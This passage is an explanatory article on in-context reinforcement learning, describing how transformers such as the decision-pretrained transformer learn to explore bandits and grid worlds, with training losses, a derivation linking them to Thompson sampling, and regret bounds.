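# Transformers trained on simulated tasks as decision algorithms: what they learn about acting in unseen tasks

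## Learning to act in a task never seen before

In-context reinforcement learning means that a neural network improves at a decision task by using a growing record of experience, while its weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning in general is finding out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most programs that do it adjust their parameters as they go, and start from nothing on the next task. Here, all the adjusting happens in advance, on thousands of simulated tasks. When the network then faces an unfamiliar task, only the record it receives as input changes from one decision to the next.

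Ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train image classifiers, is enough to produce a network that can act in a task it has never seen. Researchers give a transformer a record of interactions with a simulated task and train it to predict the best action in that task. It is not obvious why this training should produce a network that can explore, and researchers still dispute what the network has learned when it does.

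### A bandit with five arms

The simplest task of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the player pulls one of several arms and receives a payout. The first experiments in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used five arms. Each arm has a mean payout drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every pull returns that mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The player sees only the payouts. If one arm has a mean of 0.5 and another 0.7, and the player pulls each once, the worse arm will pay more about one time in three.

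So the player has to try arms more than once, and every try of a poor arm costs something. Pulling an arm to learn about it is exploration; pulling the arm that looks best so far is exploitation. The usual measure of how well a player balances them is regret, the expected reward lost by comparison with always pulling the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ the mean of the arm pulled in round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

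$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

Someone who settles on the arm with a mean payout of 0.5 when the best arm's mean is 0.7 adds 0.2 to this sum every round. Lucky payouts don't change the sum, because the formula contains only means.

A program that always pulls the arm with the best estimate so far can get stuck on the worst arm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that return a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and otherwise 0. Each arm's estimate starts at 0.5. If the worst arm happens to return 1 on its first two pulls, its estimate rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so the program keeps pulling it. Over time the estimate settles at 0.7, which is correct but still above 0.5, so the program never tries the other two.

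It does not account for how uncertain its estimates are. Bayesian methods do, by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over what the arms might pay, and updating it by Bayes' rule to a posterior after each payout. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, draws one plausible mean for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues give an example in which arm A has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, arm B 400 times in 1,000, and arm C twice in five. Thompson sampling pulls A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B almost never. These are also the probabilities, given the payouts so far, that each arm is the best. B is almost never tried again because 1,000 pulls are enough to show that it is worse than A. C has the same average as B but is still tried because five pulls leave its mean very uncertain.

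### Tasks in which actions have consequences

Pulling an arm doesn't change the bandit, but in most tasks of interest an action changes the situation. The standard model for these tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for rewards, a distribution over starting states, and the number of steps in an episode. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one-step episodes.

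Dark Room, a small grid world common in this literature, illustrates what states add. In Lee and colleagues' version, the agent moves around a room of 10 by 10 squares and receives a reward of 1 only while it stands on a goal square it cannot see. Most steps earn no reward, but an unrewarded step shows that the goal is not on that square. Once the agent has found the goal, it should walk straight there in the next episode. Each goal position is a separate task, and a probability distribution over positions is a task distribution. Thompson sampling also applies here, usually under the name posterior sampling. The agent draws a whole task from the posterior (here, a goal position that fits everything seen so far), acts as would be best in that task, then updates the posterior.

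### What the transformer does, and what counts as learning

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and outputs a probability distribution at each position. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the bandit version. Each past pull becomes one item in the sequence, a short vector that holds the arm and the payout. A linear layer turns this into a longer vector, and the network adds a code for its position. The result passes through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. A last layer converts the final position's vector into a probability for each arm. To play, one samples an arm from these probabilities, adds the arm and its payout to the sequence, and runs the network again. The weights stay the same from round to round,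 so any improvement has to come from the longer input.

The phrase "in-context learning" comes from research on language models. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They put worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input text and found that it could often answer new cases correctly. They described this as the inner loop of meta-learning, and noted in a footnote that the term left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. The same ambiguity is present in research on decision tasks.

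Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it has two loops. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes how they work in reinforcement learning. The inner loop is a learning algorithm, a function that takes the data gathered in one task and returns a policy. The outer loop draws a task, runs the inner loop on it, measures how well that went and adjusts the inner loop's parameters, repeating this many thousands of times. The inner loop learns faster than the outer loop. In a transformer, the inner loop is a pass through the network. The survey gives the example of a robot cook that must find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Training in one kitchen teaches the robot habits for that kitchen, while training in many different kitchens can teach it a procedure for getting to know a new one. This takes much more training, and the procedure may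 work less well in kitchens unlike those the robot trained in.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) gives a testable definition of in-context reinforcement learning. A model does it when its parameters stay fixed and it uses the interaction history to infer the structure of the task and choose better actions later. The history must contain evidence that improves later decisions, so reacting to a prompt is not enough. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the observable sign as in-context improvement, meaning that performance rises as relevant context accumulates. Both criteria concern behaviour, and quite different computations could meet them.

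### From RL² to the decision-pretrained transformer

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented the same scheme in November 2016, before transformers existed. Both used recurrent networks, which carry a memory (the hidden state) from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives its latest action and the resulting reward, along with any observation. RL² keeps the memory across episodes of the same task and resets it when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights to maximise the total reward over all the time the network spends in each task.

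That last choice produces exploration. An early episode spent searching a maze earns little, but it raises the reward of every later episode, so the need to explore quickly is implicit in the objective, as the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The method needs only a simulator that can produce tasks and let the network act in them, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

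On five-armed bandits with 100 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 78.7, against 74.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random choice. The Gittins index, a classical method close to the Bayes-optimal strategy, collected 78.3. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues instead trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins index's choices, the gap closed. The network could therefore represent a good bandit algorithm, but training by reward had not produced one.

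Wang and colleagues focused more on how the learned algorithm differs from textbook ones. They trained networks on two-armed bandits in which the arms' success probabilities always sum to one, so pulling either arm gives as much information about the other arm as about itself. These networks beat networks trained on independent arms when the test tasks had this link, and did worse when the test tasks lacked it.

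Their eleven-armed bandit has one arm that pays 5, nine that pay 1, and an eleventh that pays between 0.1 and 1. The exact amount the eleventh arm pays reveals which arm pays 5. The trained network pulled this informative arm once and then went directly to the arm that pays 5. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched the other arms one at a time, because it pulls only arms that might be best and the informative arm never is. Training a network to predict the best arm would not encourage it to choose the informative arm either, since that arm would never appear as a correct answer.

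Six years later Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, took reward maximisation out of the outer loop. Algorithm distillation (AD) has two steps. First, run an existing reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and save everything it does, from clumsy start to competent finish; for Dark Room they saved 2,000 such histories. Then train a transformer to predict each next action from the history before it, by minimising

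$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the earlier history and $o_t$ the current observation. The recorded player keeps getting better, so accurate prediction requires working out how good it is at this point and what a slightly better player would do next. A transformer that makes such predictions in a new task, and acts on them, should improve as the recorded player did.

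Two of the paper's checks support this reading. The transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to reach near-optimal play in a grid world, because a much shorter context shows no improvement for it to continue. The same transformer failed to explore in most settings when trained only on expert play, which does not demonstrate how to find things out. AD does not need correct answers, or a simulator once the histories exist, but it does need thousands of complete learning runs.

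The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues followed in 2023 and does not need learning runs. The transformer sees a current state and a record of play from the task, which may come from random choices, and predicts the best action in that state. Because it trains on best actions, rather than on whatever a particular learner did next as AD does, DPT needs training tasks for which somebody can compute the best action, or at least obtain a good one from another trained agent. The training does not reward exploration, but when Lee and colleagues let the network gather its own record on five-armed bandits, its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of the upper confidence bound method (UCB), a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest plausible mean.

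### A simulator in place of an assumption

Classical algorithms come with guarantees, but people design them by hand for an assumed structure. Standard UCB treats arms as unrelated. If rewards depend on a few features the arms share, a variant called LinUCB does much better, but someone has to notice the dependence and supply the features. Each new kind of structure requires this work again. The Bayesian approach is more general in principle, but Duan and colleagues note that the exact update is intractable in all but the simplest cases.

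A learned algorithm needs only examples. If the simulator generates tasks with linked arms, or with features nobody has named, training can pick up the regularity without anyone writing it down, so the task distribution serves as the prior. Beck and colleagues note that human effort is still needed, but it moves into building training environments. That seems right, and the risk moves there too. An engineer can read the assumptions of UCB directly, but those of a trained transformer lie in its simulator and in what the network learned from it. Wang and colleagues' networks, for example, did worse on independent arms because they had learned to rely on a link between arms.

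### Three accounts of what the network has learned

According to the posterior sampling account, the network chooses each action with the same probability as Thompson sampling would if its prior were the training task distribution. Lee and colleagues proved this for an idealised DPT that fits its training distribution exactly. This account is the most precise of the three, and so the easiest to refute.

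The network may only be recognizing familiar tasks. Moeini and colleagues offer this as one hypothesis for why early RL²-style networks transferred so poorly. On this account, the network finds the training tasks that most resemble the present one and acts as if it were in one of them. Performance still rises with context, since a longer record makes the match more certain, but this improvement should be limited to tasks that resemble those in training.

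The most ambitious account is that training produces a learning algorithm that works beyond the training tasks, as UCB works on any ordinary bandit. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built classification tasks from images of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels, and varied how many of these tasks a transformer trained on. With few tasks, it memorised them. With more, it recognised tasks from its training and improved on them over the course of a sequence, but did not improve on new ones. With about 8,000 or more, large enough models also learned new tasks from examples, including tasks made from pictures of clothing. Every example came with its correct label, so the models did not have to explore. The result therefore makes the account credible for decision tasks but does not establish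 it.

Suppose that every training goal in Dark Room lies in the left half of the room, and the test goal lies in the right half. A network that matches the new task to its training tasks will drift back to the left. An exact posterior sampler has no defined update once it finds the reward, because its prior gives zero probability to a reward in the right half. A general learning algorithm returns to wherever it found the reward. If the test goal is on the left, all three search for it, find it and return to it, so good results on tasks like those in training do little to show which account is true.

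The accounts also overlap. When the list of training tasks is short, computing a posterior over that list is one way of recognising them. Only the exact probabilities, while the record is still ambiguous, could distinguish a posterior sampler from a cruder matcher. Regret is too coarse a measure to separate them. Chen and colleagues found that trained transformers violate conditions any posterior sampler must meet, even when their performance closely tracks Thompson sampling.

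## How the model is trained and put to use

All three accounts are about the outcome of one training procedure, so its details matter. Lee and colleagues train the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) on a large collection of records. To make each record, a program goes through five steps:

1. It draws a task $\tau$ from the task distribution.
2. It acts in that task according to some context policy, for example random choice, and saves the resulting $n$ transitions as the context $D$. Each transition holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
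3. It draws a query state $s_q$, independently of the context.
4. It computes the best action $a^*$ in the query state from the task's hidden rewards and dynamics. This is the optimal-action label.
5. It saves the context, the query state and the label, but not the task.

The probability of drawing a particular combination is therefore

$$P(\tau, D, s_q, a^*) = p(\tau)\; p(D \mid \tau)\; p(s_q)\; \pi^*_\tau(a^* \mid s_q),$$

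where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the optimal policy for task $\tau$. The label depends on the task and the query state, and lucky or unlucky payouts in the context do not change it. The context can help to predict the label only through what it reveals about the task.

### One record from a five-armed bandit

Suppose the program draws mean payouts of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 for arms 1 to 5. The context policy then makes four pulls, with the usual noise of 0.3. Arm 2 pays 0.61, arm 5 pays 0.94, arm 2 pays 0.33 and arm 3 pays 0.72. Arm 3 has the highest mean, so the record is

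$$D = \big[(2,\,0.61),\ (5,\,0.94),\ (2,\,0.33),\ (3,\,0.72)\big], \qquad a^* = 3.$$

A bandit has only one state, so the query state is constant. The record does not include the five means. Someone who saw only the four payouts would probably guess that arm 5 is best, and arm 5 is the label in other records with almost the same payouts. The network cannot tell these cases apart, so it does best to divide its probability among the arms that could be best.

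The real contexts were longer, up to 500 pulls. To vary them, Lee and colleagues drew random pull frequencies for the five arms in each context and mixed in, with a random weight, a rule that always pulls one randomly chosen arm. As a result, some contexts cover all the arms, while others consist almost entirely of pulls of one arm.

### The loss

The network $M_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises

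$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{j=0}^{n} -\log M_\theta\big(a^* \mid s_q, D_j\big)\right].$$

Here $D_j$ is the first $j$ transitions of the context, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over records. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. It is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The sum starts with the empty context $D_0$, as in the bandit version that Chen and colleagues trained. Before any pulls, the network's prediction can only be based on how often each action is best across the training tasks.

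For the record above, a partly trained network might produce these numbers, which are invented for illustration:

| Pulls in the context | Latest pull | Probability given to arm 3 | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 1 | arm 2 paid 0.61 | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| 2 | arm 5 paid 0.94 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| 3 | arm 2 paid 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| 4 | arm 3 paid 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The terms add up to 8.39, and gradient descent changes the weights to lower the average of such sums. The label is the same in every row. Because each position in a transformer can use only itself and earlier positions, one pass gives all five predictions, or 501 for a context of 500 pulls. Training on every context length matters because a player who starts with no data will pass through all of them.

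Lee and colleagues stack each transition into a single vector and put the query state, padded with zeros, in front. They leave out positional encodings because the order of random pulls carries no information, and they shuffle the contexts. Their bandit network is small by current standards, with four layers and vectors of 32 numbers. They generate 100,000 records, set aside a fifth for validation and train on the rest for 300 passes. When actions are continuous, such as forces on a robot's joints, the network can output an action directly, and *Vintix II* (2026) uses a more flexible flow-based output head.

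In Dark Room, the same training method needs a real query state. A random walk of 100 steps supplies the context, and the query can be any square, including one the walk never reached. The label is the action given by a simple rule, which is to move up or down until level with the goal, then left or right until on it. Moving sideways first would usually take the same number of steps, so the rule also chooses between equally short paths. Lee and colleagues made 1,000 contexts for each of the 100 possible goals and excluded the data for 20 goals from training.

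### Acting with frozen weights

After training, the network can act in two ways. In offline use, it receives a fixed context from a new task and takes the action with the highest probability. Given the four pulls above, it might assign a probability of 0.40 to arm 5 and 0.25 to arm 3, and so choose arm 5, which would be reasonable on the evidence but wrong in this task. In an MDP the context stays the same throughout the episode, and each state the agent reaches becomes the next query.

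In online use, the context starts empty and fills with data from the network's own actions. On a new five-armed bandit, the network first gives each arm a probability of about 0.2. The program samples an arm from these probabilities and appends the result to the context before the next pull. In an MDP, Lee and colleagues append transitions only at the end of an episode, so the network plays its whole first episode in Dark Room with an empty context.

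The network explores only because its predictions are uncertain and it samples its actions from them. If it always chose the arm it predicted was most likely to be best, it could settle on one that happened to give high rewards early, as in Russo and colleagues' example of an agent that never leaves the worst arm. With sampling, an arm with a 10 percent predicted chance of being best still has a 10 percent chance of being pulled.

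The model's weights stay fixed when it is used on a new task, because gradient descent needs the best action as a label and nobody knows what that is. The context differs from those in training because it comes from the model's own actions rather than a separate context policy. Some later methods therefore mix the model's own histories into its training data.

### Labels from separately trained agents

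The procedure depends on step 4. In a simulated bandit, the program only has to find the largest of five numbers, and in Dark Room it applies a one-line rule. Few practical tasks have a rule this simple, and much of the work since 2023 has been about finding a substitute.

The most direct substitute for exact labels is to solve each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning and use the finished agent's actions as labels. Lee and colleagues used the common algorithm PPO to train a separate agent for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals in Dark Room, and drew the contexts from the agents' saved experience. The resulting DPT performed about as well as one trained on exact labels. It also outperformed algorithm distillation (AD), which used the same data but learned to predict the recorded actions instead of the finished agent's. With random contexts and PPO labels, the results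 were slightly worse in some settings.

This approach needs no formula for the best action, but the simulator must return rewards and allow long practice in every training task. In Dark Room, this practice took about eight million steps in total. PPO learns to solve each of these tasks, so the experiment does not show how much worse DPT performs when its labels come from mediocre agents.

### Weighting the actions of imperfect players

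Companies often have logs of many people or programs doing similar tasks with varying skill. Training a transformer to predict the logged actions would reproduce the mistakes along with the good moves. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, keep the logged actions as labels but give the better ones more weight. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) minimises

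$$-\frac{1}{mH}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{A}(s^i_h, a^i_h)}{\eta}\right)\log T_\theta\big(a^i_h \mid s^i_h, D^i\big)$$

over $m$ logged trajectories of $H$ steps. $T_\theta$ is the transformer, $D^i$ the context from trajectory $i$, and $\hat{A}$ an estimate of the advantage of an action. The advantage is the expected later reward after taking that action, minus the expected later reward when the logged player chooses as usual. With $\eta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.72, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37.

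The advantage is hard to estimate because each task may appear in only one short trajectory and the trajectories are not labeled by task. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers on all the trajectories together. One predicts the later reward from a state, the other from a state and an action, and both take the earlier part of the trajectory as context. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated advantage.

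The paper also derives the policy that this loss favours. For a known task it is the logged player's policy $\pi^b$, tilted towards better actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi^b(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big).$$

An action that the logged player never takes keeps a probability of zero. The tilt can also be mild. For the five arms above and a player who picks arms uniformly, the formula gives arm 3 a probability of 0.28 with $\eta = 1$ and 0.86 with $\eta = 0.1$, even when the means are known exactly. DPT's loss here is lowest at a probability of 1. A network trained to match the tilted probabilities can be a good decision maker, but its loss does not train it to choose each action with the probability that the action is best, as a posterior sampler would.

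In Dong and colleagues' tests, DIT came close to DPT without the labels DPT was trained on. On bandits with 20 arms whose payouts depend on ten shared features, it did slightly worse than DPT and better than versions of Thompson sampling and UCB that ignore the features. When acting online in Dark Room, it started below DPT and AD but overtook both within 40 episodes. DPT's results there differ from those in Lee and colleagues' experiments because both models trained on the same contexts, collected by a partly optimal policy instead of a purely random one. On two simulated robots, DIT beat AD and unweighted imitation, but DPT did clearly better than DIT on the harder one, a robot arm.

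In principle, DIT needs only logs with rewards, not a simulator, but the logs must contain some good actions. For Dark Room, Dong and colleagues ensured this by using the optimal policy for a fraction of the steps, while keeping the average reward below 30 percent of the optimum. That experiment therefore still required knowing the best actions. Dong and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that DIT could find near-optimal actions from random play alone.

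### Learning from random play

Random play can be enough to produce training labels if the simulator allows experiments. In *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, Chen and Paternain (2024) place the agent in a query state, try each action once, and let the agent act at random for a fixed number of steps after each. The action with the highest return becomes the label. For a bandit, they pull every arm many times and use the arm with the best average as the label. The number of pulls required for their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two best arms, so halving the gap quadruples the number of pulls.

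The method works in a grid world with one goal because a step towards the goal followed by random moves reaches it sooner, on average, than a step away followed by random moves. The actions therefore rank in the same order under random play as under optimal play. With two rewards, the orders can differ, depending on the size of the rewards and how heavily later rewards are discounted. Chen and Paternain limit their claims to bandits and single-goal navigation.

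When the methods learned from data collected by a uniformly random policy, DIT's online regret on five-armed bandits was about 3.7 times that of the new method, and the new method collected 42 percent more reward online than DIT in a 7 by 7 Dark Room. These margins show how badly the other methods cope without good actions to learn from, the situation the new method was built for. The new method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which is rarely possible with logged data or a physical robot.

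Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, do without action labels altogether. Their transformer predicts the value $Q$ of each action, meaning the total reward to expect from it, and acts by taking the highest. For each logged step the training target is

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q\big(s_{t+1}, a', D_t\big),$$

the reward received plus the best predicted value at the next step. Bad actions do no harm here, since the network learns that they are bad. And because the next value depends on the enlarged context, an action can in principle earn credit for the information it brings. DPT's labels give no such credit, so they would never point to Wang and colleagues' informative arm.

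In Dark Room, the method collected an average reward of 14.5 after training on random data and 18.3 after training on expert data. Without the context, it collected less than 0.4 in both cases. It mostly outperformed a transformer trained to predict the logged actions, but that is a weaker baseline than DPT with true labels. The method needs logs that cover the useful actions, though any policy can have produced them. It can overrate actions that are missing from the log, and it did poorly on expert data in a task with very rare rewards, where there is little reward data for estimating values.

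### Preferences in place of rewards

All these methods need rewards, which can be hard to define. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces rewards with comparisons, both in training and in use. The context contains either pairs of actions or a pair of whole trajectories, with the preferred one in each pair marked.

For pairs of actions, they train the transformer to maximise the sum of

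$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log T_\theta(a^+ \mid s, D) - \lambda \log T_\theta(a^- \mid s, D)\big]\Big)$$

over all comparisons, where $a^+$ is the preferred action, $a^-$ the other, $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ a scaling constant. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, weakens the penalty on the rejected action. Without it, the network could satisfy the comparisons by making $a^-$ very unlikely and spreading the probability over other poor actions. For pairs of trajectories, they first train a second transformer to assign rewards to single steps so that the preferred trajectory gets the higher total. They then use these estimated rewards to train a DIT.

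With comparisons of actions, the method did worse than DPT in Dark Room, except when the context came from skilled agents, where it matched DPT. On a simulated robot arm it beat DPT, even though DPT had rewards and action labels. Comparisons of whole trajectories contain less information and gave weaker results, but the model still outperformed the agents that produced the low- and medium-quality contexts. In these navigation and robot tests, the models worked offline from at most three trajectories, so the tests did not measure exploration.

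A program, rather than people, generated the preferences in these experiments. To compare two actions, it used their advantages under optimal play, which it computed exactly in Dark Room and estimated from a trained agent for the robot arm. The learner never received these advantages, but the simulator still had to determine which action was better. Comparing trajectories requires less information, because the program only has to add up the rewards in each one.

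A language model might take over the judging. In a pilot test, GPT-4.1 chose the better of two Dark Room trajectories in all 100 cases, using a short Python program to count visits to the goal. Several smaller open models did poorly because they miscounted. The judge needed the goal's location, the hidden fact that defines the task, and the prompt supplied it.

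## Theory: what the training loss asks the model to compute

If the labels are exact, the training data are unlimited and the network can fit any pattern in them, the loss alone determines the network's output for every context that training can produce. For bandits, this output is Thompson sampling, and the posterior sampling account rests on this result. The derivation also shows that some other losses lead to a rule that does not explore, and that even with the right loss the network never chooses an action just for the information it brings.

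### From the loss to Thompson sampling

Take one context $D$ and one query state $s$, and gather all the training records that share them. These records come from different tasks, so their labels differ. Let $p_a$ be the share of them with action $a$ as the label, and $q_a$ the probability the network gives to $a$. The input is the same in all these records, so the network's output is too. Its average loss over them is

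$$-\sum_a p_a \log q_a \;=\; -\sum_a p_a \log p_a \;+\; \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q_a = p_a$ for every action. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the label shares.

Those shares are posterior probabilities. Among the records with context $D$, each task appears in proportion to its prior probability times the probability that it would produce the outcomes in $D$, which is Bayes' rule. (The context policy cancels out as long as it did not know the task.) So the ideal network satisfies

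$$M(a \mid s, D) \;=\; P(a^* = a \mid s, D) \;=\; \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s).$$

One way to sample from this distribution is Thompson sampling, which draws a task from the posterior and takes the best action for that task. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the simulator's samples have already passed through a Bayesian filter, so it is enough to fit the network to them, without programming Bayes' rule into it.

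An example with two equally likely tasks illustrates this. In task A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. In task B, these probabilities are swapped. With an empty context, the network should therefore assign probability 0.5 to each arm.

Take 1,600 training records that begin with a pull of arm 1, 800 from each task. The arm fails to pay in 160 of the records from task A and 480 of those from task B. Arm 1 is the label only in the 160 from task A, so after one failure the network should give it a probability of 160/640, or 0.25. Suppose the next pull in all 640 records is of arm 2. It pays in 64 of the 160 records and 384 of the 480, so after a payout the probability of arm 1 should fall to 64/448, or 1/7.

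Both too little and too much confidence raise the loss. After the first failure, the average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives arm 1 a probability of 0.25. The average loss would be 0.69 if the network still gave arm 1 a probability of 0.5, and 0.79 if it had cut that probability to 0.05.

But the calculation does not involve rewards. With a probability of 0.25 on arm 1, a player who samples an arm from the posterior loses 0.15 on average in the next round, while one who pulls arm 2 loses 0.10. If the next round is the last, the extra loss brings no benefit, because no later round can use the information. Sampling gains little in earlier rounds either, because pulling either arm helps to distinguish the two tasks. The ideal DPT still samples, and for a given posterior it explores just as much with one round left as with a thousand.

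### Lee and colleagues' theorem

Posterior sampling keeps to one drawn task until the episode ends, while DPT samples a new action at each step, so the two can behave differently over a whole episode. For example, if an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be at either end, five squares away, a posterior sampler picks an end and gets there in five steps. DPT's training labels in the corridor are half "left" and half "right", so it moves left or right with equal probability at each step and takes 25 steps on average to reach either end.

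To close this gap, Lee and colleagues analyse a modified DPT with an extra input $\xi$. In training, $\xi$ is a list of states, each with its best action in the same hidden task. In use, it holds the states the agent has visited so far in the episode and the actions it took there. The posterior that matters is then

$$P(\tau \mid D, \xi_h) \;\propto\; P(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i=1}^{h} \pi^*_\tau(a_i \mid s_i).$$

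The agent's first step in the corridor is still left or right with equal probability. Once $\xi$ contains a step to the left, that step rules out the task with the goal on the right, so the agent keeps going left. The step records which task the agent has drawn, though it is no evidence about where the goal is.

The theorem states that for any test task $\tau_c$ and any context $D$, the modified DPT and posterior sampling produce every possible episode with the same probability:

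$$P_{M_\theta}(\xi_H \mid D, \tau_c) = P_{\mathrm{PS}}(\xi_H \mid D, \tau_c).$$

The proof is by induction over the steps of the episode. If the two methods agree up to some step, they have the same posterior over tasks, so they choose the next action with the same probabilities, and the environment responds to both in the same way.

Apart from the extra input, the theorem needs three assumptions:

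- **Exact fit.** The network's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities for every context, query and $\xi$. In partial support, Lee and colleagues cite a standard bound. If the network is one of a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that includes the true one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average squared error after $N$ records is at most $8\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/N$. But this is an average over training contexts, and the theorem needs a perfect fit on each one.
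- **Sufficient support.** Every combination of inputs that can occur in use has some probability of occurring in training. Where that fails, the loss places no constraint on the output. If all training goals in Dark Room lie on the left, a context with a reward on the right is such a case.
- **No leaks.** The context policy chooses its actions from the observed history alone. An expert's demonstrations break this rule, because an arm that the expert pulls often is probably a good one, whatever it happened to pay.

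The theorem applies to any test task, including unfamiliar ones, as long as the contexts the task produces have support. Under this condition, the model will perform as well as a posterior sampler whose prior is the training distribution, though that sampler may itself do badly on an unfamiliar task.

In a bandit, an episode is a single step, so $\xi$ is empty and the theorem applies to the original DPT. For MDPs, Lee and colleagues call the original a "convenient approximation". Ortega and colleagues warned in 2019 that an agent that updates its posterior at every step can keep switching between policies, and suggested updating only after longer stretches, such as an episode. DPT updates only at the end of each episode, but it can still switch policies within one because repeated draws from the same posterior can differ.

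The approximation isn't necessarily worse. An exact posterior sampler that goes to the wrong square in Dark Room stays there for the rest of the episode, because staying is the best policy for the task it sampled. DPT samples again at the next step, so it will probably leave the square.

### What the regret bounds promise

If the modified DPT is a posterior sampler, it inherits the guarantees that others have proved for posterior sampling. For MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and average rewards between 0 and 1, Lee and colleagues obtain an expected regret after $K$ episodes of at most

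$$\tilde{O}\!\left(C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The total grows with the square root of $K$, so the bound on the average regret per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

The factor $C$ accounts for a change in task distribution between training and testing. It is an upper limit on the ratio of any task's probability in testing to its probability in training. If training draws tasks uniformly and testing draws uniformly from a tenth of them, $C$ is 10. The proof reweights the average regret over tasks. If testing includes a goal that was left out of training, such as any of the 20 that Lee and colleagues held out in Dark Room, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

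The theorem explains why DPT explores but not how quickly it succeeds, because the bound is very loose for tasks like these, even with $C = 1$. Dark Room has 100 squares, five actions and episodes of 100 steps, which gives a bound of about 224,000 times $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring the hidden factors. An agent that never found the goal would lose at most 100 per episode, so the bound falls below that agent's maximum total loss only after about five million episodes. Lee and colleagues' online tests in Dark Room lasted 40 episodes. The bound has to hold for every prior over MDPs of this size, including priors under which each square may behave differently. In Dark Room, only the goal's position is unknown, and Lee and colleagues note that such extra structure may allow a tighter bound.

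The second bound concerns linear bandits, in which each arm's mean payout is a weighted sum of $d$ features. Only the weights change between tasks. The ideal DPT has an expected regret of at most $\tilde{O}(d\sqrt{K})$ after $K$ pulls. The usual bound for Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K})$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms. With two features and 1,000 arms, the factor multiplying $\sqrt{K}$ is 2 in the first bound and about 32 in the usual one.

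In this setting, the contexts can come from the algorithm that ignores the features. The labels come from the true task, so the network can learn how the arms are related, even though the context policy ignores this. But the bounds are only upper limits, and comparing them does not always predict which method performs better. In Dong and colleagues' bandits, with 20 arms and ten features, the factors are 10 for using the features and 4.5 for ignoring them, which would favour ignoring them. DPT still did better than Thompson sampling that ignored the features.

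### Whoever supplies the labels

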